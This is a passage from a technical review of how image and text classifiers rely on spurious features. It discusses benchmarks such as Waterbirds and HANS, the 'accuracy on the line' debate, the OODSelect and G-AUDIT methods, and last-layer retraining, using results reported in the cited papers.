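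Results from 2026 vary too. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, also fine-tuned a 50-layer ResNet on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.9% over five runs, with a spread of 3.3 points between runs. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, report 51.0% on Waterbirds for the same kind of network, compared with 72.6% in a 2023 paper, and 41.6% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% in that paper. They trained only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple set-up, so their lower figures aren't a failed replication. Across four pretrained networks and both datasets, their worst-group accuracy for ERM ranged from 20% to 84%.

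Most of this variation comes from the choice of network, training settings and evaluation data rather than chance differences between runs. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare methods from different papers. For example, a new training method that reached 80% on Waterbirds would beat one of these baselines by 29 points and another by five.

Average accuracies aren't always comparable either, because papers weight the groups differently. Roder and Schweighofer report an average of 93.6% for their network, below the 97.3% from 2019, even though its worst-group accuracy is higher. They did not weight the groups by their shares of the training set, so the rare combinations count for much more in their average. Holstege and colleagues report a third kind of average, equal-group accuracy, which weights every group equally. Suppose a network correctly classifies 99% of landbirds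 on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its average is 96.9% with the training weights and 83.5% with equal weights.

Roder and Schweighofer also removed all the counterexamples from the training set, so the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% and its overall test accuracy to 68.4%. A network that followed only the background would have scored 0% and 50%, so this one still used the bird to some extent. Its pretraining on other images may have made the bird's features more available.

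The same study tested models that had never been trained on Waterbirds. CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% and an overall accuracy of 60.0%. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that the researchers told to ignore the background, reached 70.6% for the worst group and 86.5% overall. The group accuracies alone don't show whether these models learned a correlation like the one in Waterbirds from their pretraining data or are bad at separating the two kinds of bird.

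### HANS: sentences on which a simple rule fails

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test for a different spurious feature of MultiNLI. They suspected that classifiers answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words.

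The test, called HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. One is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken string of words inside it, and the other is to assume that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. The training data favour all three:

| Rule | Training examples that support it | Training examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| All words appear in the premise | 2,158 | 261 |
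| Unbroken string of words | 1,274 | 72 |
| Complete grammatical unit | 1,004 | 58 |

(Each row includes the examples in the rows below it.) The first rule is right for 89% of the examples it applies to and the other two for about 95%, similar to how often the background matches the type of bird in Waterbirds. The 261 counterexamples to the first rule may be weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A classifier could handle those with an extra rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

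To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates that support each of three rules and five that contradict it, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. The whole set therefore breaks the correlation between word overlap and entailment, and the half labeled "not entailed" reverses it completely.

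"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four kinds of classifier, including BERT, that were trained on MultiNLI without any HANS examples. BERT was right on about 84% of the MultiNLI test examples. On HANS, its accuracy averaged 98% over the templates where word overlap correctly predicts entailment and 12% over those where it doesn't. It got every example wrong in which the subject and object were swapped, such as a premise that the senators mentioned the artist and a hypothesis that the artist mentioned the senators. It did better on some other templates, reaching 50% for clauses that follow words such as "if" or "unless".

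The sentences are not too hard for people, since three linguists averaged 97% accuracy and crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so the overlap rule can't explain their errors.

HANS has no examples with little overlap, so it can't by itself distinguish reliance on overlap from a general tendency to answer "entailment" for short, simple sentences. Editing experiments can separate the two, and *UNMASK*, the 2026 study of text classifiers, includes some. It also repeats the HANS test on models trained in the ordinary way. BERT scored about 52% overall, hardly better than guessing. RoBERTa, which has a similar design but more pretraining, scored 74.5%. If RoBERTa was still right on nearly all the examples where the rule works, it was right on about half of those where the rule fails. That is a large improvement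 on BERT, but some reliance on overlap remains.

### Lowering the correlation in steps

A graded test measures accuracy at several strengths of the correlation, not only at the two extremes. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, built one from positive and negative reviews on Yelp and Amazon. They attached one of two meaningless suffixes to the words "the" and "and". In training, 90% of the negative reviews had one suffix and 90% of the positive reviews had the other. They tested the classifier on reviews in which the suffix agreed with the label 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the time. In another version, the added text named a website as if it were the review's source.

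They fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way on 5,000 reviews per class, keeping a fifth of them for validation. The table gives the average F1 score over five runs. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and it should be close to accuracy here because the classes are the same size. The last column shows the accuracy of a rule that uses only the added text.

| Added text agrees with the label | Yelp, suffix | Amazon, suffix | Website names | Rule using only the added text |
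|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 92.9 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 90 |
| 70% | 81.9 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 70 |
| 50% | 71.2 | 70.8 | 64.8 | 50 |
| 30% | 60.2 | 60.0 | 51.4 | 30 |
| 10% | 49.2 | 49.3 | 37.8 | 10 |

The scores fall in almost a straight line, with no sudden drop, by about 11 points per step for the suffixes and 13 for the website names. This matches the earlier formula, accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × B, where p is the share of reviews in which the added text agrees with the label, A is the accuracy on those reviews, and B is the accuracy on the counterexamples. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the Yelp scores at p = 90% and p = 10% give A ≈ 98% and B ≈ 44%. The formula then predicts 71.1 at p = 50%, and the measured score was 71.2. For the website names, B is only about 31%.

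When only the proportions change, A and B determine the results at every intermediate step, so testing those steps adds little. A graded test is mainly useful for showing how much accuracy a model would lose under a moderate shift. A developer who expects the agreement to fall from 90% to 70% should expect to lose about 11 points on these reviews, even though the correlation has not reversed.

The classifier scores 49% on the most reversed Yelp test, about what guessing would give, because it is nearly always right when the suffix agrees with the label and wrong more than half the time when it conflicts. Yu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on BERT's output without changing BERT. On Amazon reviews its score fell from 87.9 to 17.8, much closer to that of the rule that uses only the suffix. Full fine-tuning therefore reduced reliance on the suffix in this experiment, probably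 because a review's sentiment was harder to extract from BERT's unadapted output.

### Screening and editing text

*UNMASK* tests which of many candidate features a text classifier uses, without asking people to label those features. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word", and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any example. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, then tests the trained classifier in two stages.

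The first stage is a screening test on examples where the cue contradicts the label. If the cue is the word "never" and the associated label is "contradiction", the test uses examples that contain "never" but are not contradictions. A classifier that relies on the word should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these than on examples without it. Suppose it does so for 30 of 200 examples with "never" (15%) and 100 of 2,000 without it (5%). A two-proportion test gives z = 5.7, a far larger difference than chance would produce, so "never" goes on to the second stage.

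Screening needs no new examples, but it has two weaknesses. Sentences with "never" may be harder to classify for some unrelated reason. Screening also uses the training data, so it could miss reliance in a classifier that has memorised them. Sagawa and colleagues' networks, for example, classified nearly every training counterexample correctly, so screening would have found almost no errors.

In the second stage, a language model rewrites each example to remove the cue while keeping the relationship between the two sentences. The program for the pattern checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the right answer hasn't changed. The researchers then compare the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. They count the cue as used if removing it lowers this probability, on average, by an amount that is statistically significant and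 above a set minimum.

Ten patterns from MultiNLI reached the testing stages. BERT used nine and RoBERTa six, each including three versions of word overlap, which supports interpreting HANS as a test of reliance on overlap. BERT used three cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not. Neither model used a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. A strong correlation in the data therefore did not show that a model relied on it.

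In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right answer. But an edit can change more than its target, and when an example contained several cues, the language model removed them together. The measured drop is therefore an upper limit on the effect of any one cue.

On film reviews, the same procedure tested 13 sentiment-related word patterns and found that BERT used none of them. BERT could still rely on words like "wonderful", because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. The rewritten review presumably expressed the same opinion in other words, and BERT's answer stayed the same, which is the right result for a core feature.

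### Better scores on other datasets

Researchers often test a model's robustness on another dataset for the same task. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) found in *Think Twice* that accuracy on the other dataset can improve even when the model doesn't rely less on the spurious features of its training data.

Researchers studied models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. Most of the models had been trained on SQuAD, a large question-answering dataset. The researchers examined seven cues, including the distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question, since models tend to choose answers close to such words. For each cue, they split the test questions into two groups, such as those with short and long distances, and measured the difference in accuracy. They drew repeated random samples from each group and counted only the part of the difference that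 remained after allowing for sampling error.

One training method is designed to make a model less confident on examples that a cue makes easy. Applying it to the distance cue raised the average score on three other datasets by 2.8 points, nearly all of it from a 7.5-point gain on Natural Questions. But the accuracy gap between the two groups of SQuAD questions grew by 1.1 points, so by this measure the model relied more on the cue that the method was supposed to counter.

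Question-answering datasets probably share the same cues. Mikula and colleagues trained models on other question-answering datasets and tested them on SQuAD. Every cue that affected the SQuAD-trained model also affected at least one of these models, and a model trained on TriviaQA had a larger performance gap than the SQuAD-trained model for all seven cues.

The two results are compatible. Suppose the cue is right for 90% of the questions in the other dataset. A model that is 80% accurate on those questions and 60% accurate on the rest scores 78% overall. If new training changes these figures to 85% and 57%, the overall score rises to 82.2%, even though the gap grows from 20 points to 28.

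The gap between groups is also an imperfect measure of reliance. Long answers are harder to mark precisely, and human annotators disagreed more on them, so Mikula and colleagues used the human gap as a baseline. A method can also close the gap by making the model worse on the easy questions, so they reported accuracy on the harder group as well. In their study, pretrained models with better scores on other datasets generally relied less on the cues. Those scores were misleading mainly as evidence of what a particular training method had changed.

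### Correlations that the group labels miss

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups someone has defined. In *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) concluded from experiments on image datasets that the group labels in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the benchmarks' spurious correlations.

On MultiNLI, BERT's worst-group accuracy across the six negation groups was 65.7%, which suggests a moderate problem. But when McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI data, it got every HANS example with a swapped subject and object wrong. The negation groups don't separate examples by word overlap, and MultiNLI has so few counterexamples to the overlap rule that they hardly affect any group's accuracy. A developer could raise the accuracy of all six groups without noticing that the model still ignored word order in such sentences.

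CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, has a similar gap. Its standard groups combine the label with mentions of eight identities, such as a religion or a gender, because models may treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. In the *UNMASK* experiments, BERT with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 92.6% but a worst-group accuracy of 59.0%. RoBERTa did far better than BERT on HANS, yet its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was lower, at 55.7%, so a model that relies less on one spurious feature does not necessarily rely less on another.

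The automated search found ten patterns in these comments. Six contained identity words, which together covered all of the eight standard identities except "male" and "female". Three had no counterpart in the standard groups: insulting language, interjections and frequent use of "you". Editing experiments indicated that both models used all ten patterns, although one failed a stricter test on BERT that removed only that pattern.

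An insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so a model that relies on insulting language to detect toxicity may be using a core feature. Screening and editing can show that a model relies on a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious for the task.

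## Whether the failure is common in naturally collected data

Researchers built most of the tests described so far, such as Waterbirds and HANS, to expose reliance on a spurious feature. A sceptic can reply that correlations rarely reverse so neatly in naturally collected data. The main evidence for this view is that, on many pairs of datasets, the models that do better on the training distribution also do better on a different one, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If the better models owed their advantage to spurious features, we would expect them to do worse on the second distribution.

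### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy, using a probit scale on both axes. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, which stretches the differences between high accuracies.

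On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was at least 0.995 for new photographs that other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure as the originals. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife cameras in new locations, it was 0.881 for pretrained networks but only 0.536 for networks trained from scratch. In the experiments that varied model size, training time or the amount of training data, models moved along the line but not off it.

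Miller and colleagues also derived such a line mathematically. Two classes form clouds of points around the centres μ and −μ in d dimensions, with noise of size σ. In the new data, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise becomes γσ. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of Δ,

probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In their simulation α/γ was 0.7, so old accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% correspond to new ones of about 72%, 88% and 95%. Every model loses accuracy, but the ranking stays the same.

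The derivation assumes that Δ is random. In 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever the classifier uses, so the shift hardly favours one classifier over another. Reversing a background correlation is a different kind of shift because it changes the feature that some classifiers have learned. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses Δ.

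### Why a rising line is weak evidence

According to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, researchers have often taken accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. But the line only describes differences between models, and all of the models may rely on the same feature. Here are three invented classifiers for the cows and camels, with the usual background in 95% of the ordinary test photographs and 5% of the reversed ones:

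| Accuracy on usual backgrounds | Accuracy on counterexamples | Ordinary test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 88.5% | 61.5% |
| 94% | 64% | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| 98% | 68% | 96.5% | 69.5% |

The three classifiers rank in the same order on the ordinary and reversed tests, but each loses 27 points when the correlation reverses. A developer could use the ordinary test to choose the best of the three, but not to predict how well it will work if the correlation reverses.

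The new data may also contain the same spurious correlation as the old. This is especially likely when researchers deliberately repeat the original collection procedure, as they did for the datasets with the highest R². If photographers usually find cows on grass, a second collection of cow photographs will mostly show grass too. Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar point about associations that are widespread in society, such as between occupation and gender. A model that relies on them can still have high average accuracy on new data but do badly on people who don't fit the pattern.

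### Inverse relations and the choice of models

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations because of the models they compared. Their main example is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, with test images from a hospital absent from training. They started from ten pretrained networks that differed only in the random seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

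Among models built on the same pretrained network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as in-distribution accuracy rose. The effect was small, with both accuracies varying by only a few points in close-up plots. To cover a wider range of accuracies, Teney and colleagues also trained groups of 24 last layers together, with a penalty when two layers responded to the same features. Some of the resulting models had clearly lower in-distribution accuracy and clearly higher accuracy at the new hospital. In several plots, the two accuracies first rose together and then moved in opposite directions.

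They then kept only the models trained in the ordinary way for ten passes, and plotted all ten pretrained networks together. The inverse relation vanished, leaving a vertical strip of models with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracies at the new hospital. Researchers who train every model to completion, or keep only those with the best held-out scores, would see only this strip.

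Teney and colleagues report inverse relations on four of five further datasets, but one of the four, Waterbirds, is artificial. On yearbook portraits from different periods, the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. The trade-off was clearer for classifying scientific abstracts by subject when the test papers came from a different period. For online comments, the trade-off was more pronounced when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network than when they trained only the last layer.

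These results show that inverse relations occur in natural data, but not how often, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency is hard to estimate. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to produce an inverse relation, so the cause isn't always a spurious feature. In Camelyon17, differences in staining between hospitals are a plausible cause, but the experiment with retrained last layers doesn't identify which feature the models used.

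### OODSelect: searching for the images where better models do worse

Salaudeen and colleagues kept the models fixed and varied the test examples instead. Their method, OODSelect, searches a test set for a subset on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower accuracy. It has four steps:

1. Train many different models on the same training data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy on held-out examples.
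2. Record in a large table whether each model classifies each out-of-distribution example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and find the S examples for which the correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on the subset is as low as possible.
4. Compute this correlation again for models that took no part in the selection.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

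correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the subset near the intended size. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to choose between settings and 20% for the final result.

For each test set, the table shows the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

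| Test data | Size | Correlation on all examples | Largest subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
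| Wildlife camera at a new location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Photographs from another dataset | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Smaller subsets often had stronger correlations, such as −0.99 for 30,000 of the chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions hold with rank correlations. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the sign changes for hospital 5 and the sketches, so a few unusual models may be responsible for the negative correlations there.

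A correlation also measures how regular a relation is, not how steep. Suppose 77% of a set of X-ray images are in the selected subset. One model is right for 70% of the subset and 60% of the rest, and another is right for 68% and 80%. Their overall accuracies are 67.7% and 70.8%, so the second model is better overall but two points worse on the subset. The MIT LIDS article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That ranking is compatible with a small loss of accuracy on those patients.

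### Whether the selection could manufacture the result

OODSelect searches for negative correlations, so finding them is unsurprising. Among tens of thousands of images, the better models will get some wrong by chance. But a subset chosen because of these chance errors should show no negative correlation in new models, which make different chance errors. Testing on held-out models is therefore a good safeguard against pure chance. In a stricter test on the X-rays, the researchers selected images using some families of network design and tested other families on them. The correlation became weaker but stayed negative.

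The safeguard is incomplete because the researchers held out models but not images. They didn't derive a description of the subset from half of the images and check whether it picked out a similar subset in the other half. The results therefore show that better models systematically do worse on these particular images, but not that the images share a feature that would cause the same failure on new ones.

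Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. If an image in a two-class task is mislabelled, a model that classifies it correctly is marked wrong. A model that correctly classifies 80% of patients would score 20% on mislabelled images, and one that correctly classifies 90% would score 10%. OODSelect would pick out such images, and new models would show the same pattern on them.

Salaudeen and colleagues' main reply to such concerns is that the most frequently misclassified images usually gave correlations near zero. This control is imperfect, since the hardest 5,000 to 10,000 X-rays gave correlations of about −0.4 (compared with −0.98 or lower for OODSelect's subsets of the same sizes). Their tests of vision-language models that they hadn't trained on these datasets are better evidence against wrong labels. The models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on the selected images,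 with a correlation of 0.94 for the X-rays. If wrong labels were the explanation, the better models should have done worse here too. The inverse relation therefore seems to come from something that models learn from the training collections. That could be a spurious feature or the collections' labelling conventions, which differ between sources.

The evidence that the subsets are coherent is mixed. Among the selected X-rays, 68% had the label "Pleural Other" (a condition of the lining around the lungs), compared with 61% of the whole test set. If these figures are for the subset of 55,000, only about 38% of the images left out had this label. Sex, race and the presence of support devices also differed significantly. For the ordinary photographs, the researchers had AI models propose descriptions of the selected images. One description of a collection of everyday objects, such as cars and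 chairs, was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers acknowledge that this approach was unreliable.

The paper's two versions make different claims. One abstract says that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, but in the conference abstract Salaudeen and colleagues write that it "can be". The experiments support the weaker claim. They are strong evidence that a high overall correlation can hide a large group of examples with the opposite relation, but weaker evidence that spurious features explain every such group.

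### Whether success on one test predicts success on another

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined whether a model that does well on one out-of-distribution test has learned the task well enough to do well on others. They studied natural language inference, using seven language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on either MultiNLI or SNLI, a similar dataset, and tested them on the other one and on six further test sets, including HANS.

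Scores on two tests could rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy repeatedly during fine-tuning and predicted each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score at the same point. They then correlated the prediction errors on the two tests, which gives a partial correlation. For example, if a model is predicted to score 60% on HANS and 70% on another test but scores 65% and 68%, the errors are +5 and −2 percentage points. A negative partial correlation means that when the model does better than predicted on one test, it tends to do worse than predicted on the other.

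The results showed no general pattern. Scores on the same two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models didn't show more agreement. Accuracy also varied widely across tests. After training on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT model averaged 86.0% on MultiNLI, 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with very similar wording. Guessing would give 50% on each.

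The experiment is a good reason not to rely on a single test, but it is weaker evidence about how far test results agree in general. When a model is only guessing on a test, its score fluctuates at random and can't have a stable relation with anything. Each model was also trained on at most 128 examples, and the main results come from three runs. Two tests may rank finished models similarly for robustness even if their scores fluctuate separately within one training run. In question answering, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) take a more direct approach in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, comparing the results of such tests with particular failures that researchers have already documented.

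### Medical images

Nobody has taken a representative sample of natural datasets and counted how many lead models to rely on harmful spurious features. Some of the best-documented cases come from medical imaging, partly because hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and procedures. In one case, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia from ordinary hospital scans, although they chose which hospitals to combine.

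On Camelyon17, a model's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicts its accuracy elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. The task has two classes, so the worst models did no better than chance. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, and neither did pretraining on ordinary photographs. Strongly altering the training images reduced it considerably. Miller and colleagues reported this dataset as one of the exceptions to the straight-line relationship they found between accuracy on the original and shifted data, so their study doesn't support a general claim that natural shifts are harmless.

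The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a skin cancer detection model that learned to associate clinicians' pen marks on the skin with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives when the marks were present. It also describes a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's images often included a ruler for tracking a tumour's growth. A model could therefore use the ruler or the image quality to predict cancer, but neither would help it classify a picture that a patient takes with a phone.

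### Auditing a dataset before training

The newspaper article is about G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that looks for such features before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it scores every recorded attribute of the data, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, on two measures. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, computed as

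H(label) − H(label, given the attribute)

where H is the uncertainty in bits, with an adjustment for chance. Detectability is how well a separate network can recover the attribute from the image itself. An attribute is a risk only if both are high, since a diagnostic model can't exploit a correlation with something it can't detect. The two measures are similar to predictivity and availability, but they don't depend on how any diagnostic model behaves.

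Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

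The height and width of an image have nothing to do with cancer, but they can reveal which camera or clinic it came from. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have inferred the original size from other traces. An audit of only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three riskiest attributes.

A utility of 0.05 is low. If the two labels were equally common, a two-valued marker with this utility would agree with the label only about 63% of the time. To estimate how much harm such a correlation could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, clearly visible marker to the images, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the marker always indicated the wrong diagnosis. At the utilities found in the real data, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper limit, because the marker was perfectly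 detectable and its correlation with the label reversed completely, which is unlikely to happen with image height at a new clinic.

The tool also found risks in other kinds of data. In two of three tasks on recognising stigmatising language in doctors' notes, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex was. In intensive care records used to predict death, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

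A trained model may not use an attribute that G-AUDIT flags. Someone with medical knowledge also has to decide whether the attribute is a flaw in the data or a legitimate sign of disease. Drenkow and colleagues expect the tool to detect problems like watermarks and chest drains automatically, but it can only score attributes that somebody has recorded. If no one recorded which images contain a ruler, the audit can't test for rulers directly, though it may flag the clinic the images came from.

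## Features a network has learned and features its output uses

A trained network can contain information that its answers don't depend on. When a network labels a gull in a forest "landbird", it may have recognised the gull but given more weight to the trees. A developer could then correct the error with little computation by changing how much weight the network gives each feature. If the network never learned to tell gulls from forest birds, reweighting its features won't help, and the developer has to retrain the whole network.

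### The last layer and linear probes

In the classifiers in this debate, every layer except the last forms the feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation. A 50-layer ResNet produces 2,048 numbers for each image. The last layer computes a score for each class by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results.

Suppose the representation contains only two numbers. One is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the other is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The network answers "waterbird" if this score is positive:

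score = w_bird × bird + w_background × background

With a weight of 1 on the bird feature and 2 on the background feature, a waterbird on land gets a score of 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. Swapping the weights changes the score to 2 − 1 = +1, which is correct, without changing the representation.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the representation while keeping the network frozen. If the probe can recover the type of bird, the representation contains that information in a form the last layer could use. This doesn't show that the network's own last layer uses the feature, or that the network learned it in training. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports that in artificial tasks, a probe on an untrained network recovered an easy feature about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

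### Evidence that the core feature is there

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks that rely heavily on the background have often learned the core feature almost as well as networks trained without the correlation. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNets on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They tested the networks on ordinary test images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

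| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without counterexamples recognised birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the other networks did. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird therefore affects the answer, but a conflicting background often outweighs it.

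These networks had seen many birds in pretraining, so the researchers also trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. As in Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks used only the top digit when it always matched the core feature, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. But when the top digit matched in 99% or 95% of the training images, a linear probe recovered the core feature nearly as well as a network trained on that feature alone.

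They used a probe because blanking out the digit can give misleading results. A black rectangle has few white pixels, and so does a 1, so a network that relies on the digit may classify the blank as a 1.

### Retraining the last layer

If the information is already in the representation, a developer only needs to fit a new last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure deep feature reweighting:

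1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training data.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels, keep all those in the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the representations of these examples, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat this with ten different balanced samples and average the weights.

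CelebA's validation set has 182 images of blond men, so each balanced sample contains only 728 images, compared with 162,770 in the training set. The results on the four standard benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | ERM, worst group | Retrained, worst group | ERM, average | Retrained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
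| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages use the group proportions of the training data, where the spurious feature helps, so some drop is expected. The worst-group figures are close to those of the best methods that retrain the entire network. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result and also freezes the feature extractor and adjusts only the last layer.

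Some later papers reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out examples are as unbalanced as the training set. To test this, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for initial training and last-layer retraining. Retraining clearly helped only when its examples were better balanced than those used in initial training, and it hurt when they were less balanced. With the benchmarks' usual proportions and no rebalancing, it never clearly beat ERM.

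So the second stage helps only because the balanced examples contain information about which feature to trust. But Hill and colleagues also provide good evidence for the original claim. A network with only its last layer trained at a given balance performed much like one trained at that balance from the start, especially on CivilComments. If unbalanced training had badly damaged the representation, the first network should have done worse.

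Retraining only the last layer was less successful at making networks classify by shape. When shape and texture conflicted, an ImageNet-trained ResNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with altered textures, which raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. At least for shape, most of the gain required a different representation.

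### How much comes from pretraining

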